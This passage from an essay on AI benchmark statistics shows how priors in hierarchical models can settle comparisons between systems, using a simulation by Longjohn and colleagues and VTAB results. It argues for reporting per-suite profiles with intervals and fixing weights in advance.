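Leaving the term out amounts to being certain that there is no shared overstatement, so it gives the same answer as the top row. In the last two rows, which allow for a large overstatement, adding 297 suites barely narrows the intervals because most of their width comes from the prior. The prior also accounts for the whole 5-point difference between the estimates in those two rows.

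The same difficulty affects smaller terms. *DEPART* (2026) analyses seven AI systems on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages and leaves out the term for effects specific to one combination of system, benchmark and language. With one score per combination, nobody can distinguish such an effect from noise.

A small amount of data from real use changes this. Suppose the company audits 100 live tasks and gets 58% ± 8.9, as in the earlier example. The audit doesn't overstate the real-use rate. Combining it with the third row gives 58.4%, and combining it with the fourth gives 57.1%, both ± 7.7. These results differ by only 1.3 points, although the two priors are 5 points apart.

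### A prior that settles the answer

A sensible-looking analysis can contain a strong prior that is easy to miss, even without a bias term. Longjohn and colleagues simulate two AI systems, here called P and Q, on tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Q is truly better by 2.5 points on the smallest task and equal on the others. In the simulated results, Q gets 115 of the 200 questions right and P gets 100, and they tie on the other two tasks. A bootstrap interval for the difference in their average scores includes zero, but the hierarchical model's 95% credible interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.1 points in favour of Q. Longjohn and colleagues conclude that the hierarchical model gave the correct result.

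The prior for each task carries as much weight as about 4,000 questions per system, and it starts Q at 52.5% and P at 50%. On the smallest task, it outweighs the data by 20 to 1. If the two systems had tied on all three tasks, the same prior would still have given Q an average lead of about 1.2 points, with an interval that excludes zero. Swapping the priors would have put P ahead by about 1.1 points on the original data, also with an interval that excludes zero. The example shows that a correct prior helps, but a reader who doesn't already know which system is better should ask for the result under several priors.

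The choice of method matters little when data are plentiful and the prior is weak. Longjohn and colleagues also analysed VTAB, a benchmark of 19 image-recognition tasks with between 711 and 73,728 test images each. For the leading system, the bootstrap and the hierarchical model both gave an average accuracy of 68.0%, with 83.4% intervals of 67.8% to 68.1% and 67.7% to 68.2% respectively. (Intervals at the 83.4% level suit comparisons by eye.) When data are scarce, the prior largely determines the result, and there are often no data on the gap between a system's performance on tests and on a company's own work.

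### Reporting a profile instead of one number

Even a valid average can hide differences between suites that the reader needs to know about. If an AI system succeeds on 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions, no single success rate describes both. A profile lists each result separately, with its own interval and a description of the tasks.

On VTAB, the choice of weights can change which system ranks first. Among the six leading systems that Longjohn and colleagues discuss, Rotation had the lowest average accuracy, at 60.4%. But it came first when they put most of the weight on structured images, which test skills such as judging how far away an object is. They draw a triangle in which each point represents one set of weights on the three kinds of images. Colours show the best system for those weights, and grey shows where the top two are too close to separate. A reader who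 cares mostly about one kind of image can find the relevant area without choosing exact weights.

Inverse-variance weights are a poor choice when suites measure different skills, because they make the most precisely measured skill count the most. Dropping the noisy suites has the same drawback. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) found that removing noisy subtasks from a benchmark made it better at predicting which training data would suit a large AI system. The paper defines noise as the variation in a system's score near the end of training. This approach makes sense for developers choosing between training runs, but a customer who removes a noisy suite may be removing the one closest to their own work.

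A profile also shows where the suites disagree. The company's three suites gave test scores of 70%, 62% and 60%. If suite A consists of short tasks and suite C of long ones, the company can use the difference to decide which work to hand over first, which it cannot do with only the average of 62.4%. Replacing the three measured scores with one pooled estimate also hides that the estimate depends largely on the company's judgement of the gap.

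Still, people often need one number. The company has to decide whether to buy the system, and a government may have to decide whether a system has crossed a safety threshold. A single index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index also makes long-run trends easier to follow. With a profile, a developer can advertise whichever line looks best, and readers who aren't given a rule for combining the lines will average them in their heads, usually giving them equal weight and assuming independent errors.

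For its decision, the company could report 62.4% ± 15.1, assuming a fully shared gap, alongside the three suites' separate results. Pooling narrows the interval only slightly, since suite B alone gives 62% ± 16.7. If the suites covered different skills, the company should weight them according to its own mix of work. It should write down the weights before it sees the scores, so that nobody can choose them to favour a particular system.
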